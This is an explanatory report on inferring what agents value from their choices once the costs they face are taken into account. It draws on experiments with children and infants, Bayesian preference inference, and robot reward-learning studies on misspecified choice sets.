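# What choices reveal about values: telling what an agent pursues, given its costs, from what it values in itself

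## How can an agent choose one thing and value another more?

We learn much of what we know about other people's wants by watching what they do. Economists infer a ranking of options from someone's choices and call it a revealed preference. Psychologists study how ordinary observers make the same inference, and computer scientists write programs that make it, a task they call inverse reinforcement learning. The inference is difficult for all of them because an agent (a person, an animal, a piece of software, or anything else that selects actions in pursuit of goals) usually has to give something up to get what it wants. It therefore tends to pursue the option whose benefits most outweigh what it must give up, which may not be the option it values most.

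Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues (2014), in *I'd do anything for a cookie (but I won't do that)*, showed children a puppet called Ernie choosing between a banana and a slice of watermelon. Each treat sits on a cardboard box that Ernie has to climb. He climbs the short box easily, but the tall one leaves him out of breath. The experimenters put no numbers on Ernie's tastes, but to illustrate, suppose the banana is worth 10 to him and the watermelon 7, and that climbing costs him 1 on the short box and 6 on the tall one.

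| Position of the treats | Treat | Worth to Ernie | Cost of the climb | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both on the short box | Banana | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| | Watermelon | 7 | 1 | 6 |
| Banana on the tall box, watermelon on the short box | Banana | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| | Watermelon | 7 | 1 | 6 |

Ernie takes the banana when both treats are on the short box. When the banana is moved to the tall box, he takes the watermelon, even though his tastes haven't changed.

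Jara-Ettinger and colleagues write the balance as a formula:

U(a,s) = R(s) − C(a)

Here *a* is an action and *s* is the state of the world it leads to. R(s) is the reward, which is how much the agent values reaching that state, not counting the cost. C(a) is the cost, which is whatever the agent gives up or suffers on the way, such as effort, time, money or risk. The utility, U, is the reward minus the cost. A rational agent picks the plan with the highest utility, which may not lead to the state with the highest reward. The banana is worth 3 more to Ernie than the watermelon, so he will go for it as long as reaching it costs less than 3 extra. Climbing the tall box costs 5 extra, so he chooses the watermelon. If the climb cost him 3.5 instead of 6, he would choose the banana.

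The cost in the formula is specific to the agent. A nimbler puppet with the same tastes as Ernie might face a cost of only 2 for the tall box, and would then take the banana (8 against 6). So two agents can choose differently even if they value everything alike, or make the same choice even if their values differ.

Ernie can value the banana more even as he walks past it, in the sense that his desire for it is stronger. In the account given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), one desire is stronger than another if the agent would act on it when all else is equal and the agent believes that it can satisfy either desire but not both. The short box with both treats on it meets these conditions, but with the tall box all else is no longer equal. This is the most common way to define strength, but some philosophers instead measure a desire by the pleasure its satisfaction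 would bring, or by how good its object seems to the agent. On those views too, an agent can strongly desire one thing and still choose another that is easier to get.

### Four sources of the gap

Cost, the source that the boxes illustrate, can keep an agent from acting at all. *The Naïve Utility Calculus* (Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues, 2016), which sets out the same group's theory at length, adds that an agent pursues a plan only if the plan's utility is above zero. If the only treat in the room were a banana on a box that cost 12 to climb, Ernie would stay on the floor. In an everyday example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Janet craves a yellow mango but has none in the house and is not willing to go shopping, so nobody watching her would see any sign of the craving.

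Feasibility differs from cost. Suppose the room also contains a mango, worth 20 to Ernie, on a shelf he cannot reach. He values it more than anything else there, but he never goes near it. A large enough reward can outweigh any ordinary cost, but raising the mango's worth from 20 to 200 would not change what Ernie does. He chooses from his feasible set, the plans he can carry out, and none of them gets him the mango. It therefore helps to keep feasibility separate from cost, even though one could describe the mango as infinitely costly. Ernie may also be wrong about what his feasible set contains. If there were a ladder behind the curtain and he didn't know about it, he could reach the mango but would still ignore it.

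An agent may also take a step only for what it leads to. In Plato's *Gorgias* (trans. W.R.M. Lamb, 1925), Socrates asks whether people who take medicine on a doctor's orders want the medicine and its pain, or want to be healthy. Polus, his opponent in the dialogue, says they want to be healthy. Socrates makes the same point about merchants who go to sea, since nobody wants the danger and trouble of a voyage, only the wealth it brings. An observer who saw only a merchant's efforts to board a ship could wrongly conclude that he valued the voyage itself.

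The last source is error. Agents act on the rewards and costs they expect, as Jara-Ettinger and colleagues stress in their 2016 paper, and expectations can be wrong. Someone who has never tasted a rambutan may pick it over a familiar fruit and regret it. Ernie might wrongly think that the tall box will cost him 2 and set off for a banana that will leave him worse off than the watermelon would have. In *How are Preferences Revealed?* (2008), the economists Beshears, Choi and colleagues name five conditions that make such mismatches likely: passive choice, complexity, limited personal experience, marketing by third parties, and choices whose costs and benefits fall at different times. A worker who keeps the savings rate that the employer set, for example, is choosing passively, and may do so because the rate suits them or because they have never thought about it.

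Of these sources, only error involves a failure by the agent. A perfectly informed and perfectly rational agent would still leave the banana on the tall box, ignore the mango and swallow the medicine. The gap between choice and value therefore need not be a sign of irrationality, and better thinking would not always close it. Several sources can also combine in one case. A merchant may board a ship as a means to wealth, prefer a nearer port because the voyage is cheaper, and be mistaken about the prices there.

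### Intrinsic and instrumental value

The medicine and the voyage illustrate a distinction that philosophers have refined since Plato. *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (Zimmerman and Bradley, 2025) defines intrinsic value as the value a thing has in itself or for its own sake. Instrumental value is the value a thing has because of what it leads to. From here on, both terms refer to value for the agent, so the question is what the agent cares about for its own sake, not what is truly good.

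A desire can be both intrinsic and instrumental. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a father wants his child to do well for the child's sake, and also because he would sleep badly otherwise. No single act of his would show how much of the desire is of each kind. Socrates is too strict when he argues that if you do something for the sake of something else, you do not wish for the thing you do.

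A related difficulty is that one desire can have many possible objects. Velez-Ginorio, Siegel and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting actions by attributing compositional desires*, describe Bob, who wants breakfast. He can cook at home, walk to the café nearby, or go to a coffee shop that is out of his way. If he cooks, he may first have to visit the grocery store, where he can pick up milk and coffee in either order. Someone who follows Bob for ten minutes might conclude that he wants to be at the grocery store. Velez-Ginorio and colleagues conclude that an observer cannot equate an agent's goals, the particular things it is heading for, with its desires. Rewards can also change while Bob's tastes stay the same, since the café loses its appeal once he has eaten a scone.

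R(s) is the reward of an outcome, and the formula doesn't require that reward to be intrinsic. Ernie may like the taste of bananas. Or he may be hungry and find a banana more filling, in which case the 10 measures the banana's usefulness, and the example leaves out what he values for its own sake. So what an agent pursues can differ from the outcome it finds most rewarding, and that outcome can differ from what the agent values in itself.

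The division between costly actions and rewarding outcomes is also a simplification. A hiker may climb a hill for the climb itself and care little about the summit. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2016) allow for such cases. They assume that observers first treat actions as costly and outcomes as rewarding, and turn to other explanations when this cannot account for what the agent does.

### Agents that act in several steps

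Ernie's choice takes a single step. Most behaviour takes many, and computer scientists have a standard vocabulary for it, which the psychologists above have borrowed. The environment is everything that determines which state each action leads to. The policy is the agent's side of the matter: it specifies which action the agent takes in each state. Given a policy, written π, the utility of a whole plan in the simplest case, where every action has a certain result, is a sum over the states that the agent passes through:

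U(π) = Σ [R(sₜ) − C(π(sₜ))]

At each state sₜ the agent collects whatever reward the state carries and pays for the action that its policy prescribes there.

Suppose Ernie can also fetch a stool. Fetching it costs him 1 and lowers the cost of climbing the tall box from 6 to 2. The banana is still on the tall box and the watermelon on the short one. Going straight for the banana still yields 4, and going for the watermelon yields 6. Fetching the stool, climbing and taking the banana yields 10 − 1 − 2 = 7, so that is now the best plan. An observer would first see Ernie pursue the stool, which is useful to him only for standing on.

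Machine learning describes this situation with two functions. A reward function gives the payoff of each single step, such as −1 for fetching the stool. A value function gives the total payoff that the agent can expect from a state onwards. With the stool in place, Ernie can expect 8, since he will lose 2 and then gain 10. From his starting position on the floor, he can expect 7. The stool's instrumental value therefore appears in the value function, while the stool affects the reward function only through the −1 for fetching it. A value function mixes what the agent cares about with facts about the environment, such as the height of a box, so despite its name it does not list what the agent values in itself.

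The value of an action also depends on what the agent will do later. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) models agents that evaluate each action by adding its immediate utility to the utility they expect from their own future choices. An agent that mispredicts those choices will misjudge the action's value, even if it knows exactly what it likes.

In machine learning, "reward" often means the payoff after costs are subtracted, which the formula above calls utility. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues note this in a footnote to their 2014 paper and use "utility" for clarity. A computer scientist who writes that a rational agent maximises reward and a psychologist who writes that it does not may therefore be describing the same agent. In this report, the reward of an outcome always means its worth before costs, but "reward function" keeps its machine-learning sense.

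Real agents do not pick the best plan every time, so most models add some randomness. The usual assumption, which goes by the name of noisy or Boltzmann rationality, is that an agent picks a plan with probability proportional to the exponential of its utility:

p(π) ∝ exp(U(π)/κ)

The number κ sets the amount of noise. When κ is close to zero, the agent almost always takes the best plan, and as κ grows, its choices approach random. If Ernie has no stool and κ is 1, he picks the banana about 95% of the time when both treats are on the short box, because its plan's utility is 3 higher. When the banana is on the tall box, he picks the watermelon about 88% of the time, because its plan's utility is 2 higher. With κ at 5, these figures fall to about 65% and 60%. Only differences in utility matter, since adding the same amount to every plan's utility doesn't change the probabilities.

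This captures one familiar kind of error, in which agents choose reliably between very unequal options and waver between close ones. It does not capture errors caused by false beliefs. If Ernie wrongly thinks that the tall box is easy, he will keep making the same mistake until he learns otherwise, and random noise does not describe such a consistent error. No one in this literature supposes that people really compute exponentials. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues present the 2016 theory as an account of how people think others decide, and they acknowledge that the economists' version of it fails to predict actual behaviour in many settings.

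### Prediction and help

Predicting what an agent will do requires knowing the reward and the cost separately. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues give the example of Sally, who jumps over a wall to get a cookie. She may love cookies so much that a hard climb is worth it, or the wall may be so easy for her that even a mediocre cookie will do. If the cookie were replaced with a duller biscuit, she would still jump if the wall was easy for her, but may well not if it was hard. The difference matters even more to anyone who wants to help, because help usually changes the costs. Someone who has seen Ernie take the watermelon and offers to fetch him a treat should bring the banana, because he likes it better. Most of the five- and six-year-olds who watched the puppet could tell which treat he preferred, but an AI system that takes its user's choices for the user's values would bring the watermelon.

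## What can be worked out from a few choices?

Someone watching Ernie sees two treats, two boxes and a puppet who takes the banana once and the watermelon once. She doesn't see the numbers behind these choices, so she has to infer from them how much he values each treat.

When both treats are on the short box, the climb costs the same whichever one Ernie goes for, so it drops out of the comparison. He takes the banana, and if he is rational it follows that

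R(banana) − R(watermelon) ≥ 0

The observer now knows that he values the banana at least as much as the watermelon. She doesn't know how much more, because he would make the same choice whether the banana was worth slightly more or a hundred times more.

With the banana on the tall box, going for it has a utility of R(banana) − 6, and going for the watermelon has a utility of R(watermelon) − 1. Ernie takes the watermelon, so the second utility must be at least as large as the first. Rearranging gives

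R(banana) − R(watermelon) ≤ 5

The 5 is the gap between the two costs. Each choice has given the observer an inequality, not a value, and together they put the difference somewhere between 0 and 5. (The true figure in the example is 3.)

She can calculate the upper bound only if she knows what the climbs cost Ernie. If she knows only that the tall box is harder for him, she can still write that the banana's extra worth is at most C(tall) − C(short), but she can't calculate that difference. The lower bound still holds, because it comes from a choice in which the costs were equal.

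### Accepted and refused costs

The same reasoning works for a single option. If an agent accepts a cost to reach an outcome, the outcome must be worth at least that much to it, so the cost is a lower bound on the reward. If the agent refuses the cost and stays put, the outcome is worth at most that much, so the cost is an upper bound.

How much the observer learns depends on the size of the cost, as Jara-Ettinger and colleagues point out in their 2016 paper. Suppose she knows only that a cookie is worth between 0 and 20 to some agent. If the agent accepts a cost of 1 to get the cookie, she can rule out almost nothing, but if the agent accepts a cost of 15, the cookie must be worth between 15 and 20. Refusals are more informative when the cost is low. An agent that won't accept a cost of 1 hardly wants the cookie, while one that won't accept a cost of 15 may still like it a good deal. An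 observer who knows the reward can also reason about the cost, since someone who passes up a large reward probably faces a high cost.

If an agent accepts one cost for a reward but refuses a higher one, the reward's value to the agent lies between the two. Liu, Ullman and colleagues, in *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions*, used animations in which a character jumps over barriers to reach one of two targets. For the first target, it jumps a low barrier but declines a medium one. For the second, it jumps the medium barrier but declines a tall one. The first target's value is between the costs of the low and medium jumps, and the second's is between the costs of the medium and tall jumps. The second target must therefore be worth at least as much as the first, even though the character reaches both equally often.

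Some choices carry no information about what the observer wants to know. In an example from a 2014 paper by Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, Cookie Monster likes cookies better than crackers, and someone wants to find out how well he climbs. If the cookie is on a short box and the cracker on a tall one, he will take the cookie however well he climbs, because it is both the better treat and the easier one to get. If the treats are swapped, he will take the cookie only if its extra worth to him exceeds the extra effort of climbing the tall box, so his choice depends on his climbing ability. An observer learns most when the option the agent likes better is also the harder one to get.

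### From bounds to probabilities

The inequalities hold for an agent that always picks the best plan. If the agent is noisy, any single choice may be a slip, and the observer can only say which rewards have become more likely. Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017), in *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*, describe the usual method. The observer takes a model of how agents choose and inverts it with Bayes' rule:

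p(tastes | choice) = p(choice | tastes) × p(tastes) / p(choice)

On the right, p(tastes) is how likely the observer thought those tastes were before seeing the choice, and p(choice | tastes) is how likely an agent with those tastes would be to make that choice. The denominator is the probability of the choice averaged over all the tastes the agent might have.

Suppose the observer thinks that the banana's worth to Ernie minus the watermelon's is 3, 0 or −3, and that these are equally likely. She knows that the tall box costs him 5 more than the short one, and she assumes noisy rationality with κ = 1. With only two options, the exponential rule gives a simple formula for the chance that he takes the banana:

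p(banana) = 1 / (1 + exp(−ΔU))

ΔU is the utility of going for the banana minus the utility of going for the watermelon. It equals the difference in worth in the first choice, and that difference minus 5 in the second. If the difference in worth is 3, for example, ΔU is −2 in the second choice, so Ernie takes the banana with probability 0.119 and the watermelon with probability 0.881.

| Banana's worth minus watermelon's | Chance of first choice (banana) | Chance of second choice (watermelon) | Product | Probability after both |
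|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.881 | 0.839 | 61% |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.993 | 0.497 | 36% |
| −3 | 0.047 | 1.000 | 0.047 | 3% |

The products add up to 1.383, and dividing each by this sum gives the last column. The observer concludes that Ernie probably prefers the banana, though she thinks there is a fair chance that he is indifferent.

Now take an observer who ignores costs. For her, ΔU is the difference in worth in both choices, and the two choices cancel out.

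| Banana's worth minus watermelon's | Chance of first choice (banana) | Chance of second choice (watermelon) | Product | Probability after both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.047 | 0.045 | 13% |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 73% |
| −3 | 0.047 | 0.953 | 0.045 | 13% |

She wrongly concludes that Ernie is indifferent, and more data of the same kind would make her more confident. Suppose Ernie faced each layout ten times and chose the same way every time. The first observer would then be 99.5% sure that he prefers the banana, and the second would be more than 99.99% sure that he is indifferent.

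The observer who counts costs gets almost all her evidence from the first choice. After it, her probabilities are about 64%, 33% and 3%. The second choice hardly changes them because the tall box is so costly that Ernie would probably take the watermelon whichever of the three tastes he had. Averaged over the three tastes, the chance that he takes it is 96%.

Jern and colleagues illustrate the same point with choices between sets of candies. If someone chooses four candies, including candy X, over a single different candy, the choice reveals very little about how much they like X, since almost anyone would take four candies over one. Someone who passes up one piece each of four other candies for a single piece of X probably likes X very much.

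The observer would learn more from the second choice if she had also thought that Ernie might much prefer bananas to watermelons. Suppose there is a fourth possibility, as likely as the others at the start, that the banana is worth 8 more than the watermelon. Its probability is 40% after the first choice but drops to 3% after the second, because an Ernie with that taste would almost certainly have climbed the tall box. This is similar to the earlier upper bound of 5, except that the second choice makes a difference of 8 unlikely instead of ruling it out.

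### High cost and high reward, or low cost and low reward?

So far the observer has known the cost gap. Often she doesn't, and then she can explain the same behaviour in more than one way. When Sally jumps over her wall for a cookie, the cookie might be worth 12 to her and the jump might cost 8, or the cookie might be worth 5 and the jump might cost 1. The utility of jumping is 4 in both cases, so noisy rationality with κ = 1 gives her a 98% chance of jumping in both. By Bayes' rule, seeing her jump therefore doesn't change how likely the observer should think one explanation is relative to the other, even if Sally makes the same jump a thousand times. To tell them apart, the observer would need to see Sally face a different wall or a different reward.

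Ernie's observer is a little better off, because she has seen one choice in which the costs were equal. Suppose she thinks the extra cost of the tall box is equally likely to be 5 or 1, and otherwise reasons as before. After both choices, her probabilities for the three differences are about 50%, 45% and 5%, so she is less sure than before that he prefers the banana. The probability that the extra cost is 5 has risen from 50% to 72%. Her conclusions about preference and cost depend on each other. If a friend now tells her that Ernie climbs well and the extra cost is only 1, the probability that he prefers the banana falls to 22%, and the probability that he is indifferent rises to 70%, because declining an easy climb is evidence against a strong taste for bananas. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues have built a model that makes such joint inferences about agents moving through more complicated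 scenes.

When several combinations of costs and values explain the choices equally well, the observer has to rely on prior beliefs to decide between them. Most people like sweets and mind wasting time, as Jara-Ettinger and colleagues note, so an observer can often guess roughly how much a stranger values a cookie or minds a detour. But the guess may be wrong, and people may too readily assume that others' costs are like their own. For example, a task may be quick for the person who wants help but slow for a colleague, and that person may wrongly conclude that the colleague doesn't help because they don't care.

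The problem arises even when effort plays no part. Jern and colleagues describe Alice, who orders a boxed lunch with an eggplant sandwich. If hers was the only box with eggplant, she may love eggplant. If it was also the only box with a cookie, she may have put up with the eggplant to get the cookie. She chose a whole box, so the observer has to guess how much she values each item in it.

### Why an agent leaves an option alone

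An agent may pass over an option because it doesn't want it, because it doesn't want it enough to justify the cost, because it can't have it, or because it hasn't noticed it. The agent has weighed the option only in the first two cases, so only those cases put an upper bound on the option's reward. For example, Ernie can't reach the mango on the shelf. If the observer thinks he could get it at a cost of 5, and sees him take the watermelon at a cost of 1, she will conclude that the mango is worth at most 4 more to him than the watermelon, when it is actually worth 13 more.

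In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) study this error in robots that infer people's preferences from their behavior. Their example is a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging. The shop also sells a cheaper packet with more peanuts, but the shopper never noticed it. A robot that assumes the shopper compared the two will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

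The formula for noisy choice shows where the assumption enters:

p(c | θ, C) = exp(β r(c)) / Σ exp(β r(c′))

Here *c* is the option the person chose, θ is a guess at their reward function, and r(c) is the option's payoff if the guess is right. β corresponds to 1/κ, so a higher β means less noise. The sum runs over every option c′ in the choice set C, which contains everything the person could have chosen. The robot sees *c* but has to guess C, and each option it adds to C is one it believes the person considered and turned down.

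Freedman and colleagues tested the effect of wrong guesses about a person's options in small simulated grids where some squares were covered in lava. A simulated person picked the best route from their own set of routes, and a robot inferred the person's rewards while assuming a different set. The researchers then measured regret, which is how much worse the robot performed than it would have with the correct set. Median regret was zero for all five kinds of mismatch they tried, so in the typical run the robot did no worse. Mean regret was highest, at 2.06, when the robot both assumed the person had an excellent route that they didn't have and overlooked some of the routes they did have. That was about nine times the mean for the next worst kind, and regret in one run reached 24.7.

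In the worst runs, the person's choice was the worst in the set of options the robot assumed. One simulated person had only two routes, both long and through lava, and took the one with slightly less lava. The robot assumed a set in which every other route was shorter and had less lava, so it inferred the opposite of the truth, that the person wanted long walks through lava.

Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers should err towards assuming too many options, since this makes the worst kind of mismatch less likely. That is a sensible way to avoid disasters, but it isn't always safe. The peanut robot goes wrong because it assumes one option too many. So did a robot in another of their simulations, which assumed the person had considered routes that avoided the lava but didn't end at the goal. The person had considered only routes to the goal, and regret was 0.67. The opposite error,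 leaving out an option the person considers, is easy to catch if the person takes that option, and the robot can then fall back on cautious behaviour.

### Does cost really subtract from reward?

All these inferences use the formula U = R − C, which assumes that cost is separate from reward and is subtracted from it. *Behavioral Modeling of Human Choices Reveals Dissociable Effects of Physical Effort* compares a linear model of this kind, in which a given extra effort always takes the same amount off a reward, with a hyperbolic alternative, in which the reward is divided by a number that grows with the effort. If the hyperbolic model were right, Ernie's second choice would put a bound on the ratio of the two rewards instead of their difference.

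The experiments mostly favour subtraction. Summerside and Ahmed (2021), in *Using metabolic energy to quantify the subjective value of physical effort*, had 20 adults push a handle against resistance and measured their energy use from their breath. The participants then chose between five minutes of easy reaching and a gamble that would leave them either reaching against a stronger resistance or sitting quietly. An additive model described the choices better than a hyperbolic one for 17 of the 20. But the experiment varied only the effort and its probability, not a separate reward, so it is better evidence about how subjective cost grows with effort than about how cost and reward combine. On average, subjective cost rose in proportion to the energy used. Individuals differed widely, however, and their sensitivity to effort was unrelated to how much energy the task took them. An observer who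 measured the energy Ernie used on the climb would therefore still not know the subjective cost that the formula needs.

Białaszek, Marcowski and Ostaszewski (2017), in *Physical and cognitive effort discounting across different reward magnitudes*, varied both the effort and the payment. They asked 114 people to choose between a smaller hypothetical payment for no effort and a larger one for squeezing a gripping device or adding up numbers. Of the seven models they compared, the best overall was one that subtracts an amount for effort from the payment. But if effort and reward were fully separate, a given number of squeezes would take the same sum off any payment. In the curves fitted to the group's median answers, 150 squeezes instead took roughly 30 zlotys (about 40%) off a payment of 80 and roughly 270 (about 9%) off a payment of 3,000. Part of the explanation may be that people value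 each extra zloty less as the sum grows, so that losing 270 from a large payment feels little worse than losing 30 from a small one. Subtraction could then still hold for what the money is worth to people, but an observer sees only the amounts of money.

Effort may also change the worth of what it earns. Zheng and Tang (2026), in *Effort produces after-effects costly for others but valued for self*, had 40 people press a button rapidly with a little finger for small sums of money and recorded a brain signal that tracks sensitivity to reward. When participants were earning a large sum for themselves, the signal tended to be stronger after harder work, though this trend fell just short of statistical significance. When they were earning it for a stranger, the signal was clearly weaker after harder work. Yet when the same people could choose whether to work, they were less willing to do harder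 work, whoever would get the money. This evidence is only suggestive, because a brain signal is not a direct measure of value. If the effect is real, R depends partly on C, and an observer cannot treat an outcome's worth as fixed while its cost varies.

Holton and Holton (2026), in *When do we experience effort?*, distinguish the absolute cost of an activity, such as aching legs on a steep hill, from its opportunity cost, which is what one could have gained by doing something else. In one of their examples, reading a difficult book is worth 10 and watching television 5, so the opportunity cost of reading is 5. The C in Ernie's formula must exclude opportunity cost, because comparing the plans already takes the alternatives into account. Subtracting the value of the other plan from each would give 5 for reading and −5 for television. The ranking would still be right, but the gap would be 10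 instead of 5, and the size of the gap matters when choices are noisy.

### When the effort is part of the reward

Inferring values from choices is harder still because an action that looks costly may not be a cost to the agent. In *The Effort Paradox* (2018), Inzlicht, Shenhav and Olivola review evidence that effort, which people and animals tend to avoid, can also add value. This value may be partly learnt. *The pleasure of effort* describes studies in which rats and children worked harder and persisted longer after earning rewards for a difficult task than for an easy one. The proposed explanation is that effort itself becomes attractive through conditioning when reward keeps following it.

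An observer can therefore break one piece of behaviour down into costs and rewards in several ways. The agent may dislike the action and want the outcome, enjoy the action and put up with the outcome, or like both. In a number-sorting experiment in *Modeling Dynamic Allocation of Effort in a Sequential Task Using Discounting Models*, a quarter of the participants kept choosing the effortful option even when it brought no extra money. Asked why, participants gave several reasons: the task was interesting, they didn't want to sit waiting with nothing to do, and they wanted to stay in practice. The same choices could come from treating the sorting as a reward, as an escape from something worse, or as a means to doing well later.

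The default that Jara-Ettinger and colleagues propose, that actions are costly and outcomes rewarding, is a reasonable first guess, since most climbing, queueing and carrying is done for the sake of something else. But observers are meant to give it up only when it fails to explain what they see, and it can explain nearly everything. If a hiker climbs a hill for the climb itself, an observer can still suppose that he thinks the view from the top is worth the effort, and the harder the climb, the more she will think he values the view. The lower bound she infers for the view's value is then false, because the climb was not a cost to him. She would discover her mistake only if he walked past an easier way to the summit, such as a free cable car.

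## Do people allow for costs when they judge what others want?

An observer who ignores the cost of Ernie's climb will wrongly conclude that he likes both treats equally. Psychologists have tested whether adults, young children and infants make this mistake.

Jara-Ettinger and colleagues propose that people, from infancy on, assume others choose the actions that bring the most reward relative to cost. People use this assumption to infer what others want and what they find hard. The researchers call this reasoning the naïve utility calculus. It is naïve in the sense that people use it without having studied it. The proposal is about how people interpret others' choices, so it could be correct even if nobody made choices that way. The researchers compare the calculus to our intuitive grasp of physics, which is too simple to be good physics but works well enough in everyday life.

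### Five- and six-year-olds

In the experiment with Ernie, the experimenter told each child that the tall box was hard for him to climb. After Ernie made his two choices, the experimenter put both treats on the table and asked which one Ernie liked most. A child who only counted choices would have had to guess. Of the 16 children, 12 named the treat Ernie took when both were on the short box.

The children might have just named the treat that the experimenter had moved. To check this, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues showed 16 other children the same choices with the treats on the table next to the boxes, so that Ernie had nothing to climb. Only 7 of the 16 named the treat he took when both treats were by the short box, about what guessing would produce.

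On its own, this result is modest evidence. If all sixteen children had guessed, 12 or more would have been right about 4% of the time, and a gap as large as 12 against 7 would occur by chance about 7% of the time. The control also doesn't rule out another shortcut. Parents often keep the best treats out of reach, so a child might have picked the treat on the tall box without thinking about Ernie's effort.

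That shortcut doesn't work in the next experiment, which used two puppets. The experimenter told the children that Cookie Monster liked cookies better than crackers, that Grover liked both equally, and that only one of them could climb the tall box. Each puppet then took the cookie when both treats were on the short box, and the cracker when the cookie was on the tall box. Neither tried to climb the tall box, yet 12 of 16 children said that Cookie Monster was the one who couldn't. This is the right inference, because Cookie Monster passed up the treat he preferred, while Grover had no reason to climb for a cookie. To check that the children weren't just assuming that cookie eaters are bad at climbing, the experimenters ran a version in which Grover preferred clovers to daisies and Cookie Monster liked both equally. This time 13 of 16 children said that Grover was the one who couldn't climb.

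Children can also set up a choice that reveals what someone is able to do. The experimenters gave 16 children a puppet's favourite treat and a less-liked one, and asked them to put one on a tall box and the other on a shorter box to find out whether the puppet could climb. Fourteen put the favourite on the tall box, the only arrangement in which the puppet's choice depends on how well it climbs.

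The children may again have felt that good treats belong in high places, so in their last experiment Jara-Ettinger and colleagues fixed the treats' positions and let children choose the puppet instead. Cookie Monster now preferred cookies and Grover preferred crackers. There was one treat on each box, and the children knew that only one puppet could climb the tall box. When asked which puppet to send in to find out who could climb it, 12 of 16 children chose the one whose favourite treat was on the tall box.

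In the four experiments, which the group also published in a journal as *Children's understanding of the costs and rewards underlying rational action* (2015), 63 of the 80 children outside the control group gave the predicted answer, a result that guessing would almost never produce. But the tasks were easy in that the children always knew either the costs or the tastes and had to infer only the other. They also only had to tell a strong preference from a weak one, or a climber from a non-climber. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues say they do not know whether children can infer costs and rewards together, as they would have to if they saw Sally jump over a wall for a cookie without knowing how hard the jump was or how much she liked the cookie.

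Younger children allow for costs when they judge character. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues describe an experiment in which two-year-olds watched one puppet start a musical toy on the first try and another only after several. At first the toddlers thought the skilled puppet was nicer. Then both puppets refused to help a parent with the toy. The toddlers still preferred to play with the skilled puppet, but they now thought the clumsy one was nicer, as if they excused a refusal when helping was hard.

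By the age of four, children also make some allowance for error. They saw two puppets each pick a rambutan over another exotic fruit. When one puppet then said "yuck", the children could tell that it was the one who had never seen the fruits before.

Other findings show that children infer preferences from choices, but they are weaker evidence that children think about costs. If someone pulls three toy frogs in a row out of a box of mostly ducks, 20-month-olds infer that the person prefers frogs, but they don't infer this if the box contains mostly frogs. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues explain the difference by effort, since rare toys are harder to find. But a child could reach the same conclusion just by noticing that three frogs in a row are unlikely to come out of a box of mostly ducks by chance. *The Child as Econometrician* (Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) accounts for several such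 results with a choice model from economics. The model assumes only that children expect people to pick the options with the greatest subjective utility.

### Ten-month-old infants

Infants can't say what a character likes, but they tend to look longer at events they did not expect, so researchers measure how long they look. Liu and colleagues showed ten-month-olds the animations in which a character jumps a higher barrier for one target than for the other. The character then appeared between the two targets, with nothing in its way, and went to one of them. Infants who had worked out which target it valued more should have looked longer when it chose the one it had made less effort for.

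Counting visits would not have helped them, because the character had reached each target equally often and turned back from each equally often. The researchers also matched the character's noises and how long its jumps lasted. They repeated the experiment with ramps of different steepness and gaps of different width.

| Obstacle | Infants | Looking time, less-valued target chosen | Looking time, more-valued target chosen | Two-sided p-value |
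|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barriers | 24 | 28.4 s | 21.8 s | 0.019 |
| Ramps | 24 | 30.9 s | 27.1 s | 0.031 |
| Gaps | 32 | 23.1 s | 17.5 s | 0.036 |

The p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large, in either direction, if infants really looked equally long at both choices.

Each new obstacle removed an alternative explanation. A jump over a taller barrier follows a longer path, and infants might have responded to the path's length instead of the effort, but the ramps were all the same length. With both barriers and ramps, the character had to go higher for the target it valued more, so infants might have learnt only that characters go higher for things they like. The gaps ruled this out because every jump over them reached the same height.

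The result for the ramps is the least secure. An earlier conference paper by Liu, Ullman and colleagues, *What's worth the effort*, reported that infants looked at the surprising choice for 30.5 seconds and the expected one for 27.1. The difference was significant only in a test for an effect in one direction (p = 0.040), and its 95% confidence interval included zero. The evidence for a difference was stronger when the researchers left out one unusual infant. The difference also depended on which choice infants saw first. Those who saw the surprising choice first looked at it for 28.7 seconds and at the expected one for 20.0, while those who saw the expected choice first looked at each for about 34.6 seconds. The conclusion therefore rests on the three experiments together. Over all 80 infants, the looking times were 27.0 and 21.6 seconds, and a difference that large would arise by chance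 less than once in a thousand times.

An older theory, the teleological stance, holds that infants expect agents to take the most efficient route to a goal, without thinking about what the agents want or feel. It explains why infants are surprised when a character keeps hopping after the barrier is gone, but not why they expect the character to prefer one target on open ground, where both routes are equally efficient. Liu and colleagues compared their cost-reward model with simpler models that used only costs, only rewards, or particular visible cues. Only the full model accounted for all their results and those of several earlier studies.

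Still, infants could pass these tests without subtracting anything, because they only had to rank the two targets. A rule such as "characters prefer whatever they overcame more to reach" would be enough. It is also unclear whether infants take the cost to be the exertion that the character feels or only the physical force that the jump needs.

### Danger as a cost

*Dangerous Ground* (Liu, Pepe and colleagues, 2022) tested whether infants allow for risk as well as effort. A character jumped over trenches that differed only in depth. The jumps were identical and always succeeded, so only the distance the character would have fallen if it had failed varied. To reach one target, it jumped a shallow trench but declined a medium one. To reach the other, it jumped the medium trench but declined a deep one.

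Thirteen-month-olds looked longer when the character later chose the target it had risked less for than when it chose the other (24.6 seconds against 21.5, p = 0.039), but this result comes from a single group of 32 infants. There is stronger evidence that infants of about this age expect others to avoid danger. When a character could jump either a deep or a shallow trench, 30 infants in the laboratory looked longer if it chose the deep one (26.5 seconds against 21.6). In a repeat of the test, 42 infants who watched at home over a video call showed nearly the same difference (22.4 seconds against 17.6).

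Infants in the laboratory had first watched a ball shatter at the bottom of the deep trench, and may have disliked the trench for that reason. The repetition at home also dealt with this possible flaw by using a soft ball, which squashed and sprang back into shape.

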